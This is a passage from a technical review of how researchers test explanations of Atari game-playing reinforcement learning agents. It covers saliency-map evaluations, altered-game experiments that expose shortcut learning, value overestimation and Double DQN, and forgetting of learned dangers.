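| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

In every game, Occlusion Sensitivity did best of these methods for the Q-value, and SARFA did best for the advantage. In Breakout, versions of LIME did even better on both. The results varied widely between situations; the first figure in the table has a standard deviation of 3.2.

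In the 2021 preprint of the study, Huber and colleagues report that none of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the score display, while maps from the other methods regularly did. This supports the idea that the score display can raise or lower all of a DQN's action values without affecting its choice.

An area above 1 for the Q-value means that the DQN gave partly black screens a higher value, on average, than the complete screen. The pixels still covered may have included enemies that lower the estimate when visible, or the network's estimates may be unreliable for screens unlike those it was trained on.

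The test also favours maps that distinguish positive from negative effects. Occlusion Sensitivity ranks regions that raise the value first and regions that lower it last. The blur method ranks both by the size of their effect, so it may uncover a dangerous ghost early, which makes the curve drop. The blur method's low scores may be partly due to this ranking, and not only to a failure to find the pixels that matter.

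The ranking changed when the covered screen contained random noise instead of black. With noise, a random map beat every method in its original settings for the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Painting patches grey instead of black raised Occlusion Sensitivity's area for the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man from 0.54 to 2.98 on noise, but lowered it from 3.08 to 0.32 on black screens, which is worse than a random map. Each map therefore shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of damage. Of these changes, painting over an enemy in the background colour probably comes closest to showing the effect of its absence.

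### A console with known wiring

All these tests are indirect, because nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained DQN uses. With image classifiers, researchers can plant an artificial feature in labelled pictures and check whether a map highlights it. Huber and colleagues argue that this is harder with a game-playing agent, because it has no fixed set of pictures and a feature may affect it only through rewards that come much later.

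In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) built two software versions of the Atari 2600 that let a researcher calculate gradients through the whole machine. Both versions match the reference emulator on 64 games, in every byte of working memory and every pixel. Because it is completely known how the console works, a researcher can check whether an explanation of it is true.

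Maier and colleagues demonstrate their method on Space Invaders, where the joystick moves the cannon. The ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero, because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, which doesn't respond to tiny changes in the input. A saliency map based on this gradient would wrongly indicate that the joystick has no effect. When they replaced the jump between positions with a smooth transition, all of the gradient for "right" fell on the cannon, and the method correctly identified "right" and "left" as opposite controls and "up" and "down" as having no effect.

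This makes it possible to check the console's mechanism, but not the agent's. Maier and colleagues did not study a trained agent or rank saliency methods. A method that fails on the known machine would be hard to trust on a neural network, but one that succeeds there could still fail on a DQN, which computes very differently. Connecting a DQN to the console might let a researcher calculate how the DQN's action values respond when a ghost moves by one pixel, including whether they rise or fall. The researcher would still have no independent record of the DQN's reasons to compare the result with, so testing claims about an agent also requires changing the game and observing what the agent does.

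## Amidar and altered games: changing the enemies to test the explanations

In the maze game Amidar, the player paints the lines of a grid by walking along them while five enemies patrol the same lines. The player scores the first time it covers each stretch of line between two junctions, and dies if it touches an enemy. Since the points come from painting, an enemy is mainly a threat, unlike the sharks in Seaquest, which are also targets. The enemies move at a constant speed along fixed tracks, so their positions depend only on how much time has passed.

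This regularity makes saliency maps hard to interpret. Suppose a map highlights an enemy just before the agent turns left. The agent may be turning to avoid the enemy, or it may have learned to turn left when that enemy reaches the top corner, using the enemy's position only to time the turn. Blurring the enemy would disturb the agent's choice in either case, so the two maps could look identical.

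A researcher can distinguish between these explanations by moving the enemy. If the agent avoids enemies, it should turn away whenever one blocks its path. If it uses the enemy's position to time its turns, it will turn at the wrong moment, perhaps into danger. Moving the enemy inside the game also produces a normal screen from which play can continue, whereas blurring the enemy produces an image that could never appear in the game.

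### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. They collected 46 claims, all about Atari games, from 11 papers in a pool of 90. In every claim, researchers treated the bright regions of a map as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims, or 7%, came with any further experiment.

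The list includes the A3C agent's "kill shot" in Pong, the dueling network's cars in Enduro, and the Seaquest diver that a DQN supposedly misunderstood as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that no experiment could disprove the claim about the diver, because "misunderstanding" is too vague. A narrower claim would be testable, for example that the DQN's action values stay the same when an enemy replaces the diver.

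Several of the untested claims are about threats. Yang and colleagues wrote that Ms. Pac-Man stayed in the middle left of the maze because the map showed two ghosts in the upper right. Mott and colleagues described an agent with built-in attention that placed "trip-wires" on both sides of its ship in Space Invaders and dodged when a bullet crossed one. Both explanations are plausible, but testing them would require moving the ghosts or the bullet.

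Annasamy and Sycara ran two of the three experiments, the extra pellet and the upside-down formation of ships, on i-DQN. The third came from Rupprecht and colleagues, who generated Seaquest screens that gave high action values. Many of these screens showed an almost empty oxygen tank, whichever action they were meant to favour, which suggested that the agent hadn't learned when to surface. The researchers then watched it play and found that it died mostly from suffocation, not collisions.

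Atrey and colleagues ran three case studies using ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. Their agents had the same convolutional layers as the 2015 DQN but were trained with A2C, so the results apply only indirectly to a DQN.

### The mirrored wall in Breakout

The first case study tested whether an agent's saliency map highlights a gap in the brick wall because the agent has learned to recognise a tunnel and aim at it. If so, the map should highlight the tunnel wherever it is.

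When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall, the saliency around the tunnel didn't move with it, whether or not they also mirrored the ball and paddle. When they shifted the wall sideways, the tunnel became less salient towards the left and more salient towards the right.

The agent therefore hadn't learned about tunnels in general, though it may still have learned to use one in the place where it usually dug. The study compared maps and didn't measure how often the agent hit the ball through the mirrored tunnel, so the result weakens the explanation more than it weakens the claim that agents dig tunnels. The tunnel maps that Lapuschkin and colleagues made for DQNs would need the same test.

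### The score display in Amidar

In Amidar, the A2C agent's maps often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to its route, and they tested this by changing the displayed number in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 at similar intervals.
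- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and counted down.

They followed the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 games for each change. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. The resets and random numbers did the most harm.

This is good evidence that the score display affected the agent's play. A likely reason is that the score shows how far the agent has got along a practised route, which is safe only if the agent keeps to schedule. A wrong score could make the agent turn too early or too late and meet an enemy it would otherwise have avoided.

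The saliency of the score, however, changed over time in nearly the same way in all versions, whether the agent was playing well or badly. In the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.27, which accounts for about 7.5% of the variation. A saliency map measures how much the digits affect the output, and misleading digits can affect it as much as correct ones.

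Zahavy and colleagues argued in 2016, from gradient maps, that their DQN based its value estimates on the score pixels, and they suggested checking this by training an agent without those pixels. The Amidar experiment makes their suspicion more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because it used a different learning method and measured reward instead of value estimates. Beylier and colleagues found that the score display didn't affect how their DQNs played Breakout, but the score may be less useful there, because a Breakout player can follow the ball, while an Amidar player on a memorised route needs some way to track its progress.

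### Does saliency increase as an enemy gets closer?

The third case study is the most relevant to threats. While watching the Amidar maps, Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies near the player were more salient. This would suggest that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies.

They recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and measured each enemy's saliency and its distance from the player (horizontal plus vertical). They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away and measured the saliency again. The table gives the correlations between distance and saliency. A negative correlation means closer enemies were more salient.

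| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, ordinary play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

The published figure for enemy 2 in the first column is −0.298, but its p-value of 0.35 fits −0.03, so a misprint is likely.

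Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency and distance had no substantial correlation. That is too strong for the blur maps of ordinary play, where all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer, so the researchers' impression from watching had some basis. But the relationship was weak, and it mostly vanished when the researchers changed the distance themselves. Enemies may come close to the player at points on its route where the agent's choice is sensitive to any disturbance. That would produce the correlation in ordinary play even if distance didn't cause it.

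One result points the other way. When the researchers moved enemy 1 closer, its blur saliency rose slightly (p = 0.01). Enemy 1 also supplied the most data, because it was salient more often than the others. But the table has ten correlations for moved enemies, and the chance of at least one p-value this low by luck alone is about 10%.

These results are evidence against a steady rise in saliency as an enemy approaches, but a competent agent need not show one. As in Pong, the threat may not affect the choice of action until the last moment when escape is possible. Such moments may be too rare to produce much correlation over 1,000 frames. The distance measure also ignores the layout of the maze, as the ghost distances in Pacman do. A better test would place an enemy in the agent's path and record whether the agent turns back.

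### A DQN on a changed Amidar board

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already altered Amidar for an agent much closer to a DQN. It combined the dueling network with Double DQN's learning rule and prioritized replay, and it trained on clipped rewards. The researchers wrote their own version of the game, which they called Intervenidar, and made one kind of change at a time before play began:

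- They removed between one and four enemies.
- They moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its track.
- They added a line to the grid.
- They painted between one and four stretches of line in advance.
- They started the player at a random place, away from the enemies.

The last two changes, to the board and the starting point, hurt play more than the changes to the enemies did. The agent mostly stood still and often died without painting a single stretch. In one example, painting one stretch in advance cut its reward to about a tenth, even though this left it closer to finishing the board. An agent that had learned to look for enemies and unpainted lines should have coped with all of these changes, but one that had memorised a route might fail as soon as the board looked different.

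For comparison, Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each altered game. These agents reached between 74% and 94% of the ordinary agent's reward in four of the games, but only 14% with enemies removed. The researchers don't explain the low figure, though a game with fewer enemies should be easier. A poor score by the original agent on that version therefore can't be attributed entirely to its failure to adapt.

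Witty and colleagues also compared the network's value estimates with the returns the agent later collected. In the ordinary game, the errors were small, and the estimates were too high about as often as they were too low. In the altered games, the estimates were consistently too high, with the largest errors where the agent played worst.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network predicts a return of 5 on both an ordinary board and an altered one. If the agent collects 5 on the first and 0.5 on the second, the error rises from 0 to 4.5 although the prediction hasn't changed. Since a Q-value assumes the best play, the prediction could still be accurate for a perfect player, even though this agent scores less. Either way, a high value didn't mean that the agent was safe, because it could be standing still and about to die.

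The researchers also tested the agent in situations that the ordinary game can produce but the agent rarely reaches by itself. Four people played 30 games each, and the agent took over from various points in these games. In other runs, it took over from another agent or after 10 or 20 random moves. Its estimates were again too high, though by less than on the altered boards. Mnih and colleagues' map of human play in Space Invaders did not show whether a DQN's values for such situations are accurate. The Amidar result is a reason to doubt that they are.

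The situations where the network played worst were also those where activity in its last hidden layer was furthest from its activity in training. So the network's activity changed in response to the new boards, but not in a way that led to sensible actions.

### DQN in other game modes

An agent may score lower on an altered game because the game is harder, rather than because the agent relied on the wrong features. To check for this, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, also trained DQNs from scratch on each altered version. The altered versions were alternative modes that the original programmers had built into the games for human players. They trained each DQN on the default mode for 50 million frames and averaged the scores over five runs.

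| Game | Change from the default mode | DQN trained on the default | DQN trained on this mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Faster and more numerous vehicles | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Freeway | As above, but vehicles can switch between two speeds | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move from side to side | 259 | 754 |
| Space Invaders | Invaders are invisible until hit | 179 | 518 |
| Breakout | Bricks are invisible until hit | 43 | 68 |

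The first Freeway mode is hard even for a DQN trained on it, so we can learn little from the low score there. The second mode is a better test because the rule of going up while avoiding cars works both there and in the default mode. The DQN trained on the default mode scored about half as much there as one trained on the second mode, and Farebrother and colleagues conclude that it hadn't learned the general rule.

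They also found that standard methods for reducing overfitting, such as randomly switching off hidden units during training, helped DQN learn features that it could adapt to new modes more quickly.

### The Pong opponent as a guide to the ball

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) later made it possible to alter many more games. The team didn't have the games' source code, so they changed values in the console's memory while a game was running. This let them recolour cars, remove enemies or swap one maze for another. The first release had 50 variations of 16 games, and the 2025 version has more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

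Their Pong variation tests the explanation that trained agents rely on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The computer opponent moves its paddle up or down toward the ball, so the paddle's height usually indicates the ball's height. Delfosse and colleagues recount that earlier work by their group had found this reliance in trained agents, which could no longer catch the ball if the researchers hid the opponent or changed its movement. Saliency maps hadn't revealed this reliance, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly.

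In the "lazy enemy" variation of Pong, the opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the agent has hit it back. The ball behaves as before, but the opponent's paddle no longer indicates where the ball is going. PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong went from winning by 16.0 points on average to losing by 12.6. People lost by 13.7 points in the normal game and by 12.2 in the altered one.

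Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, repeated the test with a DQN. Its average result went from a win by 19 points to a loss by 15. Since a game ends at 21, it went from winning about 21 to 2 to losing about 21 to 6.

The DQN's collapse is consistent with the shortcut, but it doesn't prove that the DQN ignored the ball. The network had never encountered screens in which the ball approaches while the opponent stands still, and these might upset its action values in other ways. It also did better than an agent that moves at random, which loses by about 20, so it may have made some use of the ball. The shortcut isn't inevitable. IMPALA, a method that used a larger network here, won ordinary Pong by only 9 points but won the altered game by 6.

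The shortcut also casts doubt on the obvious reading of the Pong values that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, which is that the value of "down" fell because of the ball. If that network used the same shortcut, the opponent's paddle could have caused much of the fall.

### Removing the danger

Blüml and colleagues tested trained agents on 17 games. They focused on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same, so that a harder task couldn't explain a lower score. The DQN scores below exclude the best and worst quarters of the results.

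| Game | Change | Ordinary game | Altered game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | Enemies look like pigs | 867 | 480 |
| Amidar | Player looks like a paint roller | 867 | 71 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different mazes (three versions) | 4,232 | 333 to 602 |
| Space Invaders | Shields one pixel to the right | 4,173 | 1,314 |
| Space Invaders | Shields three pixels to the right | 4,173 | 475 |
| Freeway | All cars black | 27 | 10 |
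| Breakout | All bricks red | 123 | 144 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 5,916 | 268 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 | 19 |
| Star Gunner | Flying enemies stand still | 59,269 | 235,031 |

The two games without enemies have some of the largest drops, but they are weak evidence about how a DQN responds to danger. In Seaquest, the enemies are the DQN's main source of points. Without them, the agent would have to score by rescuing divers, which Zahavy and colleagues' DQN had never learned to do. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo can earn points by punching monkeys or by climbing to her child at the top of the screen. Agents tend to learn to punch, and removing the monkeys takes those points away. PPO agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained on the version without enemies still scored 0. The original agents may therefore have failed there less because the game changed than because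 they had never found the way up.

The Amidar result with pigs is more informative about threats. The pigs move like the original enemies and are just as deadly, so only their appearance differs. A DQN that ignored enemies and followed a fixed route should have kept its score, but the tested DQN's score fell by 45%. Its play must therefore have depended on what the enemies looked like. This doesn't establish that it avoided them, because it could also have used their movements to time its own, or the unfamiliar shapes could have disrupted other features in the network. PPO agents scored slightly more with the pigs than without, so this dependence varies with the agent.

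Star Gunner is an exception to the general pattern. The DQN's score almost quadrupled when the flying enemies stood still, so new enemy behavior doesn't always disrupt its play. Stationary enemies remain visible and worth points, and are presumably easier to hit.

The effect of a new colour also depends on how it appears in the DQN's greyscale input, where two colours that look very different to a person can be nearly the same shade of grey. The all-red wall did no harm, although recolouring the bricks had made Beylier and colleagues' DQNs fail almost completely.

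To check that the changes were simplifications, Blüml and colleagues recruited more than 120 people to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the ordinary version for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. They always played it last, so extra practice probably accounts for part of the rise, but it can't explain why people improved where the agents' scores fell sharply. In Ms. Pac-Man, both people and agents scored lower in the new maze, but people lost a much smaller share of their points.

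New colours hardly affected agents that received the objects' positions instead of pixels. Most changes to the gameplay still lowered these agents' scores, so difficulty recognising objects is only part of the reason agents do worse in altered games.

### Why a fixed game rewards shortcuts

A reasonable defence of the agents is that a DQN is trained to predict the return in one fixed game, and in ordinary Pong the opponent's paddle is a reliable guide to the ball's height. If one network computed that height from the ball and another from the opponent's paddle, and the two heights always agreed in training, both networks would make the same predictions and errors, so the training target would not favour the first. The paddle is also much larger than the ball, which may make it easier to detect. On this view, the agent has solved the problem it was given, and calling its behaviour "misaligned",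 as Blüml and colleagues do, holds it to a goal that its training never specified.

The experiments partly support this reply. PPO agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained on Pong with the lazy opponent won that version by 18.1 points. In a new Ms. Pac-Man maze, PPO agents trained on the ordinary maze scored 456, while agents trained on the new maze scored 2,228. PPO could learn both tasks, so the agents failed because of what they had trained on.

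But the reply is about the agent's skill, and doesn't support the explanations people give for it. If someone claims that a DQN's values fall because the ball is getting out of reach, it matters whether the network used the ball or the opponent's paddle, however well it plays. Altering the game is a fair way to test that claim, even if it is an unfair test of skill.

Varied training can remove a shortcut by making the cue unreliable. Witty and colleagues trained one of their Amidar agents with 50 random moves at the start of each game, so that it met the enemies at different times and places. It outperformed the ordinary agent in every test and collected almost twice as much reward on the altered boards. When one enemy was moved along its track, it performed almost as well as an agent trained on that change. Halving the size of the dense layer also helped, perhaps because a smaller layer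 has less room to store particular routes.

Varying the training helps only if it changes the cue the agent relies on. CoinRun's levels vary at random, but the coin is always at the end. Delfosse and colleagues describe how agents trained on it learned to run to the end instead of to the coin. Pong has the same problem. Blüml and colleagues report training their agents with a 25% chance that the console would repeat the previous action, which makes it hard to memorise an exact sequence of moves. But the opponent's paddle still followed the ball, so the shortcut worked as well as before.

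## Errors in the value estimates: too-high predictions and forgotten dangers

A value estimate can rise and fall at the right moments and still be wrong about how many points are coming. Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent, for example, predicted too many points on altered boards. A plain DQN usually overestimates even in the unaltered game it trained on, and a major cause is the maximum in its training target.

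### Why the highest of several noisy estimates is too high

The target for each step includes the highest estimated action value in the next situation. Every estimate contains some error, and an action is more likely to come out highest if its error is positive, so the target tends to be too high. Suppose all 18 joystick actions are worth exactly 5, and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest of 18 such errors averages about 1.8 standard deviations, or 0.9, so the highest estimate will average about 5.9. With six actions, as in Space Invaders, it will average about 5.6.

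A DQN computes all its outputs from the same hidden units, so their errors aren't really independent. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove that the bias doesn't depend on independence. If m actions are equally good, their errors add up to zero and the average squared error is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least

√(C / (m − 1))

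For 18 actions with errors of about 0.5, this is at least 0.12.

A target that is too high raises the prediction for the step before it, which raises the target for the step before that. If the maximum adds only 0.01 in every situation and the discount factor is 0.99, the error in a game that never ends builds up to 0.01 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.99.

Less error builds up shortly before a death, because the target for a fatal step contains no maximum. If death is certain in ten decisions, nine of the targets include the extra 0.01, which adds up to about 0.09. In the earlier example, where certain death in ten decisions lowered the return by 4.52, the network's estimate would fall by about 5.4, so overestimation would exaggerate the danger. In a real network the errors differ between situations, and they may well be larger in rare ones such as the last second of a life.

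### Predicted and obtained returns

To measure the error, van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQNs with the 2015 settings and averaged their value estimates at regular intervals during training. They then let the best trained networks play and calculated the discounted return that followed each situation. If the estimates were unbiased, the final averages should match the average of these returns.

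Researchers observed some overestimation by DQN in all 49 games they tested. In all six games they plotted, its estimates ended up well above the returns it obtained. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates grew so much that the researchers needed a logarithmic scale to plot them, and DQN's scores dropped when this growth began.

Their remedy, Double DQN, changes only the training target. DQN's frozen copy of the network both picks the best next action and supplies its value. In Double DQN, the current network picks the action and the frozen copy supplies the value:

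y = r + γ · Q(s′, a\*; θ⁻), where a\* is the action with the highest Q(s′, a; θ)

Suppose three actions are each worth 5. The current network estimates them at 5.3, 4.9 and 4.8, and the frozen copy at 4.9, 5.2 and 5.0. DQN uses the copy's highest value, 5.2. Double DQN picks the first action, because the current network ranks it highest, and uses the copy's value for it, 4.9. With Double DQN, an overestimate in one network inflates the result only if the other network also overestimates the same action.

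The two networks share many errors, since one is an older copy of the other. Right after each refresh they are identical, so Double DQN's target is the same as DQN's. In a tuned version, van Hasselt and colleagues therefore refreshed the copy a third as often.

Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the returns it obtained, and those returns were often higher than DQN's. As with the Amidar agent, DQN's predictions could in principle exceed its own returns and still be correct for a better player. That is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Double DQN's small change to the target removed much of the difference between predictions and returns.

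On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median over 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. The effect varied between games:

| Game | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,012 | 15,150 |
| Wizard of Wor | 3,393 | 5,204 |
| Seaquest | 5,286 | 7,995 |
| Space Invaders | 1,976 | 3,155 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,311 | 3,210 |
| Pong | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| Breakout | 401 | 375 |
| Amidar | 740 | 702 |
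| Asteroids | 1,629 | 931 |

### Which errors hide a threat

An overestimate may not affect play. Suppose an enemy is about to hit the player, who can move aside or stay put. The table shows the true action values and two ways the network could misestimate them.

| Action | True value | Both 3 too high | Only "stay" 5 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move aside | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Stay | 0.25 | 3.25 | 5.25 |

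If the network overestimates the values of "stay" and "move aside" by 3 each, the action gap is still 4.75 and the agent moves aside. The agent stays and dies if the network overestimates only "stay", by more than 4.75.

Overestimating all actions in a state equally can still distort the agent's choice one step earlier. If every action in a dead-end corridor is overestimated by 2, the agent still chooses the same action inside the corridor, but the target for entering it is 1.98 too high after discounting. The agent may then prefer the corridor to a safer route. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that overestimates spread wrong information in this way about which situations are better than others.

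Training corrects some of these errors. When an agent stays put because its value estimate is too high, it loses a life, and training on that step then lowers the estimate. Later training can undo this correction.

In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) tested Double DQN on 57 games and found that it still overestimated action values in all but Montezuma's Revenge. Their alternative trains two sets of action values on different batches of steps and uses each set to evaluate the next action that the other ranks highest. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and raised scores in 47.

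More accurate predictions didn't always bring better play. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave the two sets separate networks, overestimation fell further, and the predictions were often too low. This version beat Double DQN by 23% on their summary score, while the version with shared hidden layers beat it by 31%. Separate replay memories reduced overestimation again but made the version with separate networks play much worse.

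Both studies average the errors over whole stretches of play, so they can't show whether a network overestimates more when an enemy is close, which is what matters for a hidden threat. Finding out would require sorting the same errors by distance to the nearest enemy or time left until a death.

### Blank frames at the start of a game

A DQN takes a stack of four frames as input, but only one frame exists at its first decision. The usual software fills the other three places with blank frames, so the stack doesn't contain four real frames until the fourth decision. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that this padding caused the wrong value estimates they had found for opening screens.

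The padding could easily cause errors in filters that detect motion, because every object on the screen seems to have just appeared. The network also has few padded stacks to learn from, since they account for three of the 1,800 decisions in a two-minute game.

The error can't spread back through the game as an overestimate does, because no earlier step leads to the opening screens. But it could mislead someone reading a value trace, because a sudden change in the first fifth of a second may reflect the last blank frame leaving the stack rather than an enemy. Zahavy and colleagues suggest repeating the first real frame instead of using blanks, and testing whether that helps.

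### How a network could forget a danger

An agent that has learned to avoid a certain kind of death may hardly ever encounter it again. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) argues that a DQN will then forget the danger. The old examples drop out of the replay memory, training on other situations changes the shared weights, and nothing keeps the estimated value of the fatal action low. Eventually the agent makes the mistake again, relearns to avoid it, and the cycle repeats. A table with a separate value for every situation wouldn't have this problem, because training on one entry doesn't change the others.

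With the 2015 settings, the replay memory holds a million decisions, or about 18.5 hours of play. Training draws each one about eight times before deleting it. If a certain kind of death happens at random about once every two million decisions, the memory contains no example of it 61% of the time.

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the role of the memory in preventing forgetting, although it used simulated parking and a different algorithm, soft actor-critic. Its agents learned several parking tasks one after another and kept their earlier skills as long as enough examples from earlier tasks remained in a memory of a million steps.

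Lipton and colleagues demonstrate the forgetting in a toy problem called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1 and moves about 0.01 left or right at each step. The reward equals the position, so it increases as the player climbs, but going past either end is fatal. The solution is to climb and turn back before the edge. A small DQN learned this quickly, but with further training it began always moving right and kept falling off.

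A lack of examples may not fully explain why the network forgets dangers. Lipton and colleagues trained a DQN more often on stored catastrophes, but it did no better than an ordinary DQN. If the network had forgotten the danger only because it no longer trained on it, the extra training should have helped.

### A second network that predicts death

Their own remedy adds a "fear model", a second network with the same design as the DQN except for its output. It estimates from the screen the probability F(s) that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. When the agent dies, the situations within the fear radius of the death go into a danger buffer, and earlier ones from that episode go into a safe buffer. The danger buffer keeps its examples permanently, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. Each training batch for the fear model is half danger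 and half safe examples.

The DQN's target then includes a penalty:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′) if play continues

y = r − λ if the step ends in a catastrophe

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty and grows gradually from zero early in training. The published formula leaves out γ, although the paper includes it in the ordinary DQN target.

F overestimates the probability of danger, because dangerous situations are far more common in the training batches than in the game. Suppose one situation in 100 is within the fear radius of a death, and a certain kind of screen leads to death that soon 10% of the time. A model trained on batches that are half dangerous and half safe would give that screen an F of about 0.92. The penalty therefore makes the agent more cautious than a penalty based on the true risk would.

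For the Atari games, Lipton and colleagues used a fear radius of 5 and a λ of 0.5. If the fear model fully predicts a death, the agent loses 0.5 points on entering each of the last five situations and another 0.5 for the death itself, or about 3 points in total before discounting. Unlike the loss of future points, this penalty affects even an agent that has never scored.

The penalty can also make the agent avoid good moves. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, if the best player spends at most a share d of its time in danger, the average reward per decision falls by at most λ × d. With λ = 0.5 and d = 2%, the limit is 0.01. An agent that earns a reward of 1 every 20 decisions averages 0.05 per decision, so it could lose up to a fifth of its reward. In Seaquest, d could be larger than 2% because the player has to approach enemies to shoot them.

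### Did the Atari agents forget?

In Adventure Seeker, agents with the fear model stopped dying within 14 games. Lipton and colleagues then tested the method on three Atari games and counted every lost life as a catastrophe.

| Game | Score compared with DQN | Lost lives compared with DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Higher | Similar |
| Asteroids | Higher | Fewer |
| Freeway | Learned to score, while DQN scored 0 | Not described in the text |

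These results show better play, but they are weak evidence of forgetting. The Freeway DQN never scored during the few thousand episodes of the test. Losing a life carried no penalty, so it had no learned danger to forget. The fear model gave it a reason to dodge cars before it had crossed the road. In Seaquest, the agent lost lives about as often with the fear model as without it. We would not expect this if the method worked by stopping the agent from forgetting its mistakes.

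Ordinary Atari agents also die too often for the forgetting argument to apply to death in general. If a life lasts 30 seconds, the replay memory contains about 2,200 deaths. An agent could more plausibly forget one unusual kind of death, but a count of all lost lives would not reveal this. A useful control would have been a DQN with a fixed penalty for each death and no fear model. If it did as well as the agent with the fear model, the penalty would explain the gains, and the permanent danger buffer would be unnecessary.

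Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) found in *Trial without Error* that Atari agents never stopped repeating mistakes they were penalized for. In Pong, an A3C agent made these mistakes less often only when its learning rate was set to zero, which suggests that it kept making them because of forgetting.

### Interference within a single game

*On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) gives better evidence that DQNs forget within one game. The researchers trained an agent until its score stopped improving, then copied its network into a second agent. The second agent started every game from the point where the first had reached its highest score, and trained only on what came after. This training couldn't damage the first agent's play earlier in the game.

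The second agent raised the median score by 17% for DQN and by 25% for Rainbow. Training the original Rainbow agent for twice as long raised it by only 3.3%, and doubling the network's capacity raised it by 7.4%. Fedus and colleagues conclude that a single network can't learn the later part of many games without getting worse at the earlier part. But the second agent had far more practice at the later part. Training the original agent for longer only partly makes up for this, because that agent still starts each game from the beginning.

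They then tested for interference directly by dividing games into segments by score, training a Rainbow agent on one segment and measuring its prediction errors in the others. In Pong, the errors in other segments mostly fell, as one would expect when every rally is much the same. In Breakout they often rose, and training on later segments increased errors in earlier ones more than the reverse. A Breakout agent learning to play with a half-empty wall can thus get worse at predicting the return for a full one. The measurements don't show whether the predictions became too high or too low, or whether the agent lost the ball more often as a result.

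More recent work studies forgetting as a general problem in reinforcement learning, with less attention to danger. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports that forgetting in Q-learning was high and unstable with small replay memories, and that intermediate sizes worked best. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) changes the hidden units so that fewer of them respond to any one input, which limits how much training on one situation changes the network's output for others. In *Learning To Play Atari Games Using Dueling Q-Learning and Hebbian Plasticity* (2024), the highest Breakout values rose early in training and then collapsed. The paper attributes the collapse to forgetting caused by a memory full of a single action, but this was one small experiment, and the collapse could have had other causes.

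A researcher could test for forgotten dangers directly and fairly simply by saving screens from just before several kinds of death and recording a DQN's action values for them throughout training. If the network forgets a danger, its estimated value for the fatal action should rise gradually after the last example has left the replay memory and before the agent makes the mistake again.
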